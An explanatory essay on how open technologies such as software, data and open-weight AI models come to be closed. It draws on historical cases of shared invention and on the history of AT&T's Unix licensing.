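# When Openly Shared Technologies Are Closed Again: Historical Conditions and the Outlook for Open-Weight AI

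## What does it mean to close a technology that was open?

To close an open technology is to end or restrict outsiders' freedom to obtain, study or reuse it. Software firms have done this with operating systems and databases, research agencies have done it with genomic data, and governments have tried to do it with published cryptography. The current case is artificial intelligence (AI), where several leading developers let anyone download their models but in most places remain free to withhold the next one.

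Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, is a small example. It published its source code for five years, then stopped in April 2026. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Bailey Pumfleet gave security as the only reason, saying that attackers can now use AI to scan public code for weaknesses. The company left a version called Cal.diy open for hobbyists, but the code behind its own service is now private. That code had already changed a great deal from the open version, with rewritten systems for logging in and handling data. Pumfleet hopes to reopen it one day. Anyone who copied the older code still has it, along with the license that came with it.

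### What an owner can take back

The owner of an open technology can nearly always decline to share anything further. People who publish under a common open licence don't promise to keep working on the project, or to release later work on the same terms, as the lawyer Kyle Mitchell points out in *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”* (2023). So the owner can keep the next version private and stop fixing faults in the current one. Anything that runs on the owner's own computers is even easier to withdraw, because users never had a copy. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its online service in mid-2026, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Researchers can lose access to an online database in the same way. Where each user needs individual permission, as universities did for AT&T's Unix operating system, the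 owner can stop granting it to new users.

A lasting licence continues to cover copies already made, even if later versions are closed. The copyright grant in the *Apache License 2.0*, one of the most widely used software licences, is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Older licences, such as version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, are less explicit. In 2018, a few people suggested that contributors to Linux might pull their code in protest at a new code of conduct. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, asked its outside lawyer to examine the licence. Its *Conservancy Adds Expanded Section To Copyleft Guide On GPLv2 Irrevocability* (2018) explains that contributors may refuse to grant permissions in future but cannot withdraw those they have already granted.

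The short MIT and BSD licences don't mention revocation. The general legal rule is that whoever grants a licence can revoke it at will, but open licences nearly always arise through contracts, and the law also protects people who have reasonably relied on a promise. Mitchell and the colleagues he has consulted think revocation would be difficult at best and perhaps impossible in practice, since nobody can track down every copy. But he wonders whether this will last, because most software now reaches its users through a few central repositories, and a large company might one day pay for a court fight over a revocation notice. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a new right that would let contributors to AI models force users to update the models or stop using them.

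Closing a technology is more effective than this suggests, because old software accumulates bugs, security holes and incompatibilities. Mitchell (2022), in *Switching Open Software Terms*, observes that the closure becomes more complete in effect as the owner does more work under the new terms. A fork, an independent continuation of the project from its last openly licensed version, can halt the decline. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, compared the forks OpenSearch, Valkey and OpenTofu with their respective originals, Elasticsearch, Redis and Terraform, and found that the forks drew contributors from a wider range of organisations, especially where a neutral foundation ran them. Whether a closure holds therefore depends a good deal on whether outsiders have the people and the motive to continue the project themselves.

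### Permissive, copyleft and source-available licences

Copyright covers source code, so others need the owner's permission, called a licence, to copy or change it. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose, and such licences come in two kinds. Permissive licences, such as MIT, BSD and Apache, allow nearly everything, including building a product on the code and keeping the product's source code secret. Copyleft licences require those who build on the software to share their own source code on open terms too.

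Blue Oak Council's *The Blue Oak Guide to Copyleft* sorts copyleft licences into families by how far the sharing condition reaches. Under weak copyleft, people who hand out copies must share their changes and additions. Strong copyleft, which includes the GPL, extends this to larger programs that contain the software. Network copyleft also covers people who only run the software for others over the internet. This matters commercially because a cloud company can sell the use of a database without giving anyone a copy.

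A source-available licence lets people read the code but restricts some uses, usually competing commercial ones. The boundary with copyleft is not always clear. MongoDB, a database company, submitted its Server Side Public License to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, but withdrew it when rejection looked certain. The Open Source Initiative's *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* says the licence takes away rights that users had before. Yet Blue Oak Council lists it in its network copyleft family, and Mitchell (2019), in *SSPL Was Not Commons Clause*, thought the dispute made everyone involved look petty. However the licence is classified, it gave MongoDB's users less freedom than the old terms did.

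### Four means of closing

One way to close an open program is to change the licence for new versions. Under copyright law, a substantial piece of new code is a new work, so its owner can put it under any terms, while the older code in the program keeps its original licence. Users of the new version need permission for all the code in it, so they must comply with both licences. They could extract the old code and use only that, but in practice they go back to the last version before the change. Anyone who adds to permissively licensed code can change the terms for new versions in this way, but with copyleft code only someone with rights in all the contributions can, which is why companies ask outside contributors to sign agreements.

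A new licence can discourage commercial use without forbidding it. Álvaro Trigo moved fullpage.js, a website component, from MIT to the GPL and charged customers who did not want to meet the copyleft condition. Mitchell notes that businesses dislike the GPL so much that it works almost like a ban on commercial use. Owners can also add a licence to old versions, as many projects did when the GPL's third version appeared, but this gives users more choice without closing the technology.

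One way to close an open technology is to **withhold its successor**, which takes no legal step. The old version stays available on its old terms, but the developer never releases the new one, or offers it only as a paid service. Whoever makes the successor can do this, even if they didn't own the original. For example, a company can take permissively licensed code, improve it and sell the result as a closed product. Cal.com withheld a successor, as did OpenAI when it kept the weights of GPT-3 after publishing those of GPT-2.

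The custodian of an open data collection can close it by requiring people to apply for access. Under this arrangement, known as controlled access, the custodian gives the data only to applicants whom it has approved and who accept conditions. This requires control of the server but not copyright in the data. The custodian's control weakens once approved users have their own copies. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) considers controlled access unreliable for downloadable AI systems because researchers share credentials and files with one another, but still considers it a barrier worth having.

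**Legal prohibition.** Only a government can use this method, and it is the only one of the four that binds people who have no dealings with the owner. The usual instrument is an export control, a law that requires permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments can also prohibit use. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, recounts that in July 2026 senior US officials raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese AI models. Unlike relicensing, such a law can make it illegal to use existing copies. The copies would still exist, however, and RedMonk doubts that such measures would keep models out of reach.

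### Weights, APIs and open-weight models

The core of a trained AI model is its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, stored in a file that can be several hundred gigabytes. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. Or it can publish the file, which lets others download it, run the model on their own machines, and fine-tune it (train it further on material they choose).

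An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, but that does not make it open source. Source code is the form in which a programmer would choose to modify a program. When the Open Source Initiative looked for the equivalent in an AI system for *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, nobody had a clear answer. The definition it settled on in 2024 requires more than weights. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, developers must also provide detailed documentation of the training data if they cannot share the data itself. Few developers do this. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, published by RedMonk, sorted 68 prominent models in 2026 and found that 28 were closed and 40 had downloadable weights. None of the 40 came with the full training code that open-source AI would require.

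A programmer who forks a database has everything needed to write its next version. By contrast, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot reproduce an AI model from scratch without its training code and data. They can adapt the weights they hold, but the next generation requires a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. When a developer withholds a successor, its users therefore have no cheap equivalent of a fork and depend on another developer choosing to publish a model.

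Licences give developers less control over weights than over code, so a developer who wants real control has to withhold the weights. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, and Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data". If he is right, a licence that rests on copyright may not bind someone who finds the file. Enforcement is doubtful even if a licence is binding. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

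A developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close a model once its weights have been published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their pages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removal is a significant barrier for casual users, but determined ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

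### Openness as a scale

Several arrangements fall between a secret model and a fully public one. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, described them in 2023 as a gradient with six levels, based on the AI systems that developers had announced since 2018.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Solaiman's example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; sometimes not even news of the system's existence | Google's Imagen |
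| Gradual or staged | Successive parts or sizes of the system over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app through which to put queries | Midjourney |
| API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

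Greater openness makes outside research and auditing easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control. The G7's digital ministers have since officially adopted the view that openness is "a spectrum", which their *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* (2026) divides into four tiers. The *Vision* reserves "open weights" for models under an open-source licence and calls the rest "weights available". Tse and colleagues, however, like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call a model open-weight if the public can download it, whatever the licence permits.

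A single ladder of openness does not capture changes within a rung. A developer can stay on the "downloadable" rung for years while giving outsiders less and less, in any of at least four ways.

The licence is the most visible means of closing a technology. Of the 40 downloadable models in RedMonk's sample, half carried an open-source licence and half had restrictions. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, limits commercial use above a certain number of users and forbids using the models to train competing ones.

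Delay is the time between a model's launch and the publication of its weights. Early delays mostly allowed for safety reviews. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. RedMonk thinks today's delays are more often commercial. It reports that the wait is usually 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American ones, if the weights are published at all. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in June 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so a hundred-day delay is equal to most of that gap.

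Size matters because a developer can publish a small model and keep its flagship, the most capable model it offers to the public. Alibaba licensed a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache terms and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under commercial restrictions (the parameter count is roughly the number of weights). Size also determines who can use what a developer publishes. A small model can run on a personal computer. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes what is available from what is accessible, calculates that running the largest Llama 3.1 model locally takes at least $200,000 of graphics processors, not including servers.

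The remaining dimension is what the developer removed from the model before release. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. A filtered model can have the same licence, release date and size as an unfiltered one, so to learn what is missing, outsiders have to test it or trust the developer's documentation.

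## Why do firms share a technology, and when does the reason lapse?

A firm that gives away a technology usually expects other people to improve it or expects to sell more of something else it makes. Both motives have a long history, and in several industries historians can date roughly when they lapsed.

### Collective invention

In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen described how ironmakers in Cleveland, in north-east England, improved their blast furnaces between 1850 and 1875. They spent little on research, but they told their competitors how they had built each furnace and how well it ran. They gradually built taller furnaces and blew hotter air into them, and fuel costs fell. Allen called this process, in which rival firms freely release technical information and each makes small improvements to a common design, "collective invention".

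*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how Cornwall's copper and tin mines shared steam engine designs. The mines needed engines to pump out water, and their coal came by sea from Wales. James Watt's patented engine used far less coal than earlier ones, but he and his partner Matthew Boulton charged the mines a third of the saving and refused to license local engineers who wanted to improve it. When the patent expired in 1800, the mines stopped ordering engines from them. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which published the design and performance of each engine. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in Cornwall, took out no patent, and let anyone copy it.

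An engineer wrote in 1844 that changes made since 1821 had raised the average engine's output per bushel of coal from 28 million pounds of water lifted one foot to more than 50 million. Nuvolari credits the journal with speeding up the improvement. But high-pressure steam arrived at almost the same time, so the efficiency figures alone don't show how much of the gain came from sharing and how much from a better engine.

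His explanation of why the mines shared is more persuasive. Nobody had a reliable theory of steam engines, so comparing many engines was the best guide to building the next one. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when a neighbouring mine's engine improved. Engineers worked from one commission to the next, and good published results won them more work. Mine owners also remembered Watt's patent and largely avoided patented designs, including one from 1841 whose first engine ranked second for efficiency in the journal.

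### How sharing ended in weaving and steel

Bessen and Nuvolari (2017), in *Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents*, argue that firms can share a new technology with rivals and still profit while producers using the older, costlier method set the price. The usual economic objection to sharing is that rivals will copy the improvement, produce more and push the price down until nobody makes a profit. They argue that this happens only after the new technology has displaced the old one.

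Ignoring the cost of the machines, suppose hand weavers spend $10 making a piece of cloth and power-loom mills spend $6. While there are too few mills to supply everyone, cloth sells for about $10. A mill that cuts its cost to $5 earns $5 a piece, even if a rival mill copies its method. Once the mills can supply the whole market, competition brings the price down to about $6. The inventive mill then earns $1 a piece if it keeps the method to itself, and nothing if every mill has it.

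In Bessen and Nuvolari's model, a patent on the same improvement is worth more than four times as much after the old technology is gone as it was before. The model shows that a firm gives up little by sharing early, but not that sharing is profitable. Even early on, a firm would rather charge for a licence if it could negotiate one cheaply. It shares when negotiating is expensive and it expects improvements in return.

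The accounts of the Boston Manufacturing Company, an early American cotton mill, support the first half of this explanation. Between 1817 and 1823 it earned $8,354 from patent licences and paid $718,000 in dividends. A licence for one loom brought in a single payment of $15, while a loom making cloth earned over $200 a year. The company's chief mechanic kept inventing but stopped taking out patents after 1821, and his later improvements spread quickly through the industry. Power looms had replaced hand looms for coarse cloth by 1833. Loom patents rose sharply from that year, and inventors patented all the significant advances of the 1840s and 1850s.

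American steelmakers also shared a technology and later restricted it. From 1866 the owners of the patents on Bessemer's process, a fast way of making steel, licensed them as a pool. The licence required each mill to open its plant to the pool, and the leading engineers met often, in the words of one of them, "as a band of loving brothers". In 1877 a new pool restricted its patents to the existing mills and stopped seeking members. American Bessemer steel had grown from under 1% of the country's rail supply in 1867 to 57% in 1877. Iron rails still made up most of the rest, so the steelmakers restricted access well before steel had fully replaced iron. The restriction did not work especially well, since several new firms still entered the business.

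Cornwall is less informative about how sharing ends. *Lean's Engine Reporter* appeared until 1904, after cheaper deposits elsewhere had undercut Cornish mining, so the sharing outlasted the prosperity that had funded it. That leaves two cases in which sharing faded roughly when the model predicts, and Bessen and Nuvolari concede that other causes probably contributed in one of them, weaving.

Peter Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* (2003) compares American steel with the early personal computer, from 1975 to 1985, and puts more weight on who was sharing. Hobbyists and start-ups experiment and pass their results around a social network. Some of them then found an industry, and if the new firms keep their research secret, the network disappears. This can happen without anyone withdrawing what was already shared, because the people who used to exchange results now have employers who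 prefer that they don't.

### Why aircraft designers stopped sharing

For most of the nineteenth century, people trying to build flying machines had nothing to sell. As Meyer explains in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention*, they shared designs through clubs, letters, visits and journals, and treated patents as a form of publication. Two leading experimenters, Lawrence Hargrave and Alberto Santos-Dumont, refused on principle to patent their aircraft. Octave Chanute collected the known experiments in a book in 1894 and corresponded with many inventors, including Wilbur and Orville Wright.

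*The role of patents in the history of aviation* (Hamdan-Livramento, 2018) reports that the Wrights left this community once they realised that their machine could work and might make money. They applied for a patent in 1903 and later sued competitors. Chanute criticised them for learning from the others and then refusing to share.

The wider change came a few years later, after public flights had convinced people that aeroplanes worked. Meyer (2025), in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918*, assembled data on about 14,000 patents and found that annual applications more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910. Firms were slow to join in:

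| Period | Share of aeronautics patents with a firm as applicant |
|---|---|
| 1880–1899 | 1.3% |
| 1900–1905 | 1.8% |
| 1906–1910 | 4.5% |
| 1911–1914 | 8.0% |
| 1915–1918 | 24.3% |

The first rush therefore came mainly from individuals hoping for a business that barely existed. Companies accumulated many patents only when the First World War brought large military orders. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of closure, because a patent also publishes the design, and during the war many inventors stopped filing to keep their work from the enemy. But it is clear enough that sharing weakened when people began to expect revenue, years before most of them had any. Meyer suggests that the early experimenters shared because they cared most about solving the problem of flight, and by 1908 that problem had been solved.

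### The complement argument

Collective invention explains sharing among people who improve the same thing. A firm may also give something away because it sells something else. Two products are complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other, as with printers and ink. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued on his website, Joel on Software (2002), that a company should try to make its product's complements as cheap as possible, ideally by getting many competitors to offer interchangeable versions. Microsoft sold MS-DOS, an operating system for personal computers, so it gained when computer makers undercut one another.

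Spolsky used this to explain why large public companies were paying programmers to write software that anyone could have free. *Laws of Tech*, a later essay on the same strategy, lists his examples, which include IBM, Sun and Hewlett-Packard funding free software and Netscape publishing its browser's source code. His examples are short interpretations of corporate motives, unsupported by records like the Boston company's ledgers. Sun is also an awkward example because it sold computers, and its Java system let the same program run on anybody's computer, which made Sun's own computers easier to replace.

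If the argument is right, openness depends on a business outside the shared technology. The reason to share weakens if competitors begin selling the same complement, since the firm then pays for software that helps them as much as itself. It also weakens if the firm leaves the complementary business, or if someone else's free product would keep the shared product's price low anyway. A firm that decides to earn its money from the shared product now wants that product to be expensive. The same reasoning applies to AI developers that sell chips or cloud computing.

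The management scholars Melissa Appleyard and Henry Chesbrough call a firm's shift from an open strategy to a closed one "reversion" in *The Dynamics of Open Strategy* (2017). In an earlier model of software by Alfonso Gambardella and Bronwyn Hall, which Bessen and Nuvolari cite, sharing similarly ends when the leading innovators can earn more from exclusive control.

### An open-or-close inequality

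These accounts fit into one comparison. A firm will keep a technology open while

**extra profit from complements + value of outside contributions > forgone revenue + expected harm or liability**

Each term measures the difference between releasing the next version openly and keeping it closed. Copies already in circulation don't count, because the firm cannot recall them. Forgone revenue is what the firm could have earned by charging for the technology or by keeping competitors from using it. Expected harm is the probability of damage multiplied by its cost to the firm.

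A hypothetical company gives away mapping software and sells the surveying instruments that work with it. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| What changes | Complements | Contributions | Forgone revenue | Expected harm | Benefits against costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 9 against 7 | Stays open |
| Rival instruments work with the software | **2** | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 against 7 | Closes |
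| Outside programmers move to another project | 5 | **1** | 5 | 2 | 6 against 7 | Closes |
| Customers become willing to pay for the software | 5 | 4 | **9** | 2 | 9 against 11 | Closes |
| The chance of a $200 million legal claim rises from 1% to 3% | 5 | 4 | 5 | **6** | 9 against 11 | Closes |

The weaving, steel and aircraft cases mostly belong in the fourth row. Excluding others was worth little at first and became valuable as the market changed, even though outsiders still had useful ideas. Cal.com's stated fear of attackers scanning its code belongs in the last row.

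Several small changes can together cause a company to close its technology, just as one large change can. If only contributions fall, from 4 to 3, or only forgone revenue rises, from 5 to 6.5, the company keeps the technology open. If both happen, the benefits of sharing total 8 and the losses 8.5, so the company closes it, and observers will probably blame whichever change came second.

Closing also has costs, such as legal work, angry users and the risk of a fork. If those come to $1 million, the company in the last example will stay open despite its half-million loss. Reopening has costs too, so two firms with identical prospects may sensibly behave differently if one started open and the other closed. A firm can also compromise with, for instance, a source-available licence, which may recover some of the forgone revenue without driving away every contributor.

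Outsiders seldom know these amounts, and the firm may be guessing as well. The inequality is therefore more useful for identifying which changes push towards closure than for predicting the year it will happen.

### What the inequality leaves out

Firms also share to gain a reputation, to attract staff, because their leaders believe in it, or because the law requires it. If publishing its software saves the mapping company $1 million a year in hiring and pay, recruitment adds 1 to the left-hand side. Reputation can be added in the same way, as long as the firm benefits from it and the benefit isn't already counted under recruitment. In Cornwall, much of the benefit from reputation went to the engineers personally. Employees with careers to build may therefore want more openness than their employer has reason to support.

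Conviction fits the model only partly. A founder who would sacrifice up to $3 million a year for openness adds 3 to the left-hand side, enough to prevent every closure in the table. But this amount is hard to measure. If the only evidence of conviction is that a firm stayed open at a loss, the model can explain any outcome and predicts nothing. What people said and gave up beforehand is better evidence. Conviction also belongs to particular people, so a firm can lose it suddenly when a founder leaves or sells. No finite term can represent someone who would refuse to close at any price, as Hargrave and Santos-Dumont apparently would have.

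A firm deciding whether to share a technology can count the risk of a fine as part of the expected harm, but a legal order to share or withhold it removes the choice. In 1917, with the country at war, the US government set up an association through which aircraft makers licensed their patents to one another. Germany created a similar body that year. The designer Hugo Junkers evidently judged it better to keep his patents and was reluctant to contribute them, but Hamdan-Livramento reports that the Nazi government later forced him to. AT&T began licensing Unix while a 1956 consent decree restricted the businesses it could enter, so its early openness is weak evidence of what it would have chosen freely.

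## Why did AT&T stop sharing Unix on easy terms?

Unix is an operating system, the software that manages a computer's files and runs its other programs. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote the first version in 1969 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. In the mid-1970s a university could get Unix and its source code for about $150. Ten years later AT&T was marketing it as a commercial product, many lecturers had stopped teaching from the code, and several groups of programmers were writing replacements.

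AT&T announced its restrictions on teaching in 1979, when the old antitrust rules still applied and nobody had agreed to a break-up. Antitrust law mattered a great deal, but this timing doesn't fit the usual explanation that the law forced AT&T to share Unix until the government broke the company up and released it from the duty.

### The 1956 consent decree

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment. AT&T's local telephone companies bought equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, and the government wanted to split Western Electric off. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the split. The case ended without a trial in January 1956 in a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides have accepted.

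The decree let AT&T keep Western Electric but barred AT&T from any business other than public communications services, with a few exceptions such as government work and directory advertising. Western Electric could make only the types of equipment that the Bell telephone companies used. AT&T also had to license its patents to anyone who applied, free to nearly all applicants for patents issued before the decree and at a reasonable royalty for later ones. Licensees could also buy the manufacturing drawings and specifications. A later judge in the same case, Biunno (1981), gave a section-by-section summary of the decree in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, which includes nothing about software.

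The patent clause had a measurable effect. It freed 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all US patents then in force, and more than half of them had their main use outside telecommunications. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, as a rough measure of the inventions that built on them. They compared each Bell patent with other owners' patents from the same year and technical class that had the same number of citations before 1949. The sample of 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 others included only patents published before the lawsuit, in case the lawsuit had changed what Bell chose to patent.

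Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. Bell's patents began to receive more in 1955, after the company offered compulsory licensing to settle, and the gap closed in 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. In the first five years, citations from other companies rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and only about 6% among large, old companies. Patent examiners added some of these citations, which makes the measure noisy, but the timing of the increase closely fits the decree.

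Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telecommunications, the industry the government had meant to open up. A rival could now use Bell's inventions to make a telephone, but the Bell companies still bought theirs from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones to their network. Free access helped those who could sell in other markets. Unix later spread in a similar setting, among universities and computer makers that did not compete with AT&T's telephone business.

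### Cheap for universities, expensive for companies

Universities were asking AT&T for software as early as 1967, and by 1972 a handful wanted Unix. In *The Business Evolution of the Unix System* (1985), Otis Wilson, who managed Unix licensing at AT&T, gives the company's side of what followed. Bell Labs at first sent Unix out royalty-free under short letter agreements, but within months there were too many requests, and AT&T's patent licensing department took over.

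The Catholic University of Nijmegen in the Netherlands obtained a licence in December 1974 for an administrative fee of $150. According to Ritchie in Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices*, the licence allowed free use within the university for teaching and research, but prohibited disclosing the software "or methods and concepts utilized therein" to outsiders. Ritchie found this peculiar, because he and Thompson had already published the concepts in a journal. Licensees could read and change the code but share it only with one another, so Unix was never open source in the modern sense.

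AT&T offered Unix users no help. Wilson says it repeated its policy at every gathering of users: "As is, no support, payment in advance!" Users fixed the system themselves and shared their fixes. Cole, a programmer who was then a student at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the memoir *UNIX* that one site would mail another a photocopy of the signature page of its licence, and the two would then exchange code freely.

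AT&T's lawyers tried to stop corrections to Unix from circulating. *Two Bits*, Kelty's (2008) history of free software, retells a story about a tape of some fifty corrections that Thompson had collected, many of them probably written by people outside Bell Labs. The lawyers kept delaying its release until somebody "found" a copy on the road outside the laboratory. The lawyers then telephoned every licensee and threatened trouble for anyone who did not destroy the tape.

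Businesses first asked for Unix in 1974. Some managers at AT&T wanted a price high enough to discourage these buyers, while Unix's developers wanted a low one that would encourage experiments. The company settled on what it thought the market would bear. A collector, segaloco (2023), transcribed its price sheets from the early 1980s in *Some AT&T Promotional Material/Pricing from Early 80s*. The table combines these sheets with the university prices that Ritchie reports and a 1984 price letter reprinted in AUUGN's *The Australian UNIX Users Group Newsletter* (1984).

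| Version | University source licence | Commercial source licence, first machine | Each further machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth Edition (1975) | About $150 | $20,000 | $6,700 |
| Seventh Edition (1979) | $400 in 1983 | $28,000 | $9,400 |
| 32V, for DEC's VAX computers (1979) | $400 in 1983 | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| System III (1981) | $400 in 1983 | $43,000 | $16,000 |
| System V Release 2 (1984) | $800 | $43,000 | $16,000 |

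The transcription lacks some of the version names, so the Seventh Edition and 32V rows are identified by the titles of the manuals sold with those versions. *AT&T prices for Unix v7 in 1981* (Gromnitsky, 2023) gives the same $28,000 price for the Seventh Edition.

The university price covered only teaching and research. A university that wanted to run its student records on Unix paid far more, $16,000 by 1984. Cole told the Unix historian Peter Salus that he and a fellow programmer at Carnegie Mellon went on hunger strike until the university bought a full $20,000 licence. Hall (1984), in *News article on AT&T*, recalls that the California State system paid a single fee of $300 to license 27 machines for teaching, about $11 a machine.

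### The Seventh Edition and the classroom

The Sixth Edition of Unix had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, so students could work through it in a term or two. John Lions, who taught computing at the University of New South Wales in Australia, built courses around it. In 1977 he produced a book containing the source code of the kernel, the central part of the system, with a line-by-line explanation. Few students had been able to study a real operating system this way before.

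Lions's book was awkward for AT&T, which treated Unix as a trade secret. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. AT&T let Lions supply single copies to people who already had a Sixth Edition licence, and Bell Labs later briefly distributed the book itself under similar limits. Students made photocopies, then made more copies from those. Kelty calls Unix "the most widely and deeply understood trade secret in computing history".

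In June 1979, an AT&T lawyer, Al Arms, announced the terms for the Seventh Edition of Unix at a meeting of the Unix users' association, USENIX, in Toronto. *The Daemon, The GNU and the Penguin* (Salus, 2005) reports that fees went up and that the academic licence no longer automatically permitted classroom use. Andrew Tanenbaum, who taught operating systems in Amsterdam, described the change more strongly, as a ban on studying the source code in courses. He wrote that many universities dropped Unix and taught theory instead.

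AT&T had tightened the terms on a new version, much as database companies would do decades later. Tanenbaum thought AT&T had realised that Unix was a valuable product and feared losing its trade secret. This is plausible because more companies had reason to pay for the Seventh Edition, which was far larger than the Sixth, had much better programming tools, and was the first version designed to move easily between different makes of computer. Each class that studied the code also made it harder for AT&T to argue that the code was secret.

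Outsiders could have predicted some of this. AT&T had been charging businesses market prices for about five years, its licences had always contained a secrecy clause, and it was already restricting Lions's book. Licensees also knew about the threats over the tape. But none of these signs pointed to 1979 in particular, and a lecturer who had been teaching from the Sixth Edition without trouble could reasonably have expected to continue.

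The new terms soon led to a competitor, Minix, a small system that worked like Unix but contained none of AT&T's code. Tanenbaum wrote it and published it with a textbook in 1987. By the end of the decade, its online discussion group had about 40,000 members.

### From research project to product

The government sued AT&T again in November 1974, this time to break it up. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (1984) says the suit accused AT&T of using monopoly power to hold back competitors in telecommunications. While the case was moving towards trial, the telephone regulator decided to let AT&T sell terminals and data services through a separate subsidiary. The Justice Department objected that this would violate the 1956 decree, but in September 1981 Judge Biunno ruled that it would not.

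In January 1982 AT&T and the Justice Department announced a settlement under which AT&T would give up its local telephone companies and the 1956 limits on its business would end. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its opinion and modified judgment in *United States v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1982) that August, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984.

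AT&T began preparing Unix for sale before the court's judgment. In late 1980 Western Electric took over Unix's funding and distribution. The company combined several internal versions into System III, turned research notes into manuals and set up support for government users. In January 1983, five months after the judgment, AT&T released System V with training and technical support, reversing its policy of supplying Unix "as is". A new sales department cut the backlog of more than 200 licence requests to a handful within six months.

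This change was much easier to foresee than the one in 1979. The break-up suit had been public for more than seven years when the parties settled, and Biunno's ruling had already expanded what AT&T could sell. System III was on the market by November 1981, two months before the settlement. The Wall Street Journal's *Desktop Computers Provide New Demand For AT&T's Unix System* (1982) reported that AT&T hoped to use Unix to win customers in the computer market it could now enter.

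Once AT&T was free to sell Unix, many people could buy it for less. Computer makers that installed it on desktop machines had paid a royalty of $750 per machine, but by November 1982 they were paying as little as $100. The 1984 price letter set the fee at $60 for a system with one or two users, rising to $7,000 for more than 64, after an initial payment of $25,000. The commercial source licence stayed at $43,000, and AT&T (1985) quoted the same price for a new version that ran on Intel processors. The university price doubled to $800 but was still small. It covered any number of machines if the university listed them all at the start, and the Australian newsletter advised readers to list every computer they could find.

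The source code was harder to get, because computer makers usually sold Unix in binary form, as machine instructions without the source code they were produced from. Cole says that from the mid-1980s, as universities moved to machines from newer makers such as Sun, many students found it hard to see AT&T's code at all. Most of these users had lost access although their university's licence had not changed. Kelty also dates a slowdown in sharing to the early 1980s, when manufacturers started competing through their own features.

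Extra charges irritated universities that held source licences. In an online discussion, *honeydanber uucp available*, one user complained that AT&T wanted $1,000 per machine for a communications program when a System V source licence for the whole campus had cost $800. The user's university stayed with Berkeley's version of Unix.

Manufacturers had a more serious complaint. Cole (2018) recalls in the post *Thoughts on UNIX Licensing vs UNIX Technology* that AT&T changed the commercial rules with every release, after companies such as DEC, Hewlett-Packard and IBM had begun investing in Unix. Rotow (1988), a reseller, complained in *Giant Price Hikes for System V Release 4* about the new release's price and compared it unfavourably with Release 2, for which a licence for one or two users had started at $50. Also in 1988, several large manufacturers formed the Open Software Foundation to develop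 their own version of Unix, with founding principles that called for fair and stable licensing terms.

As a concession, AT&T agreed in a joint announcement with Unix International to let companies license parts of System V without making their products conform to its standard. Tech Monitor reported that the minimum fee for Release 4 was $60 a copy, the same as in 1984, though the maximum had risen to $10,000. Manufacturers seem to have minded the loss of control over their own products at least as much as the fees.

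### Did the decree make AT&T share?

Cole, who used Unix as a student and later built systems with it, says the 1956 decree required AT&T to make Unix available to anyone who asked. Wilson, who ran the licensing, calls this a popular misconception. By his account, the decree didn't mention software, so AT&T had no specific duty to license it and was also free to sell it. Managers could have asked the Justice Department for a ruling, but few wanted to reopen the subject. Instead, they licensed Unix through the procedures the decree had set up for patents and told everyone that AT&T didn't intend to enter the software business.

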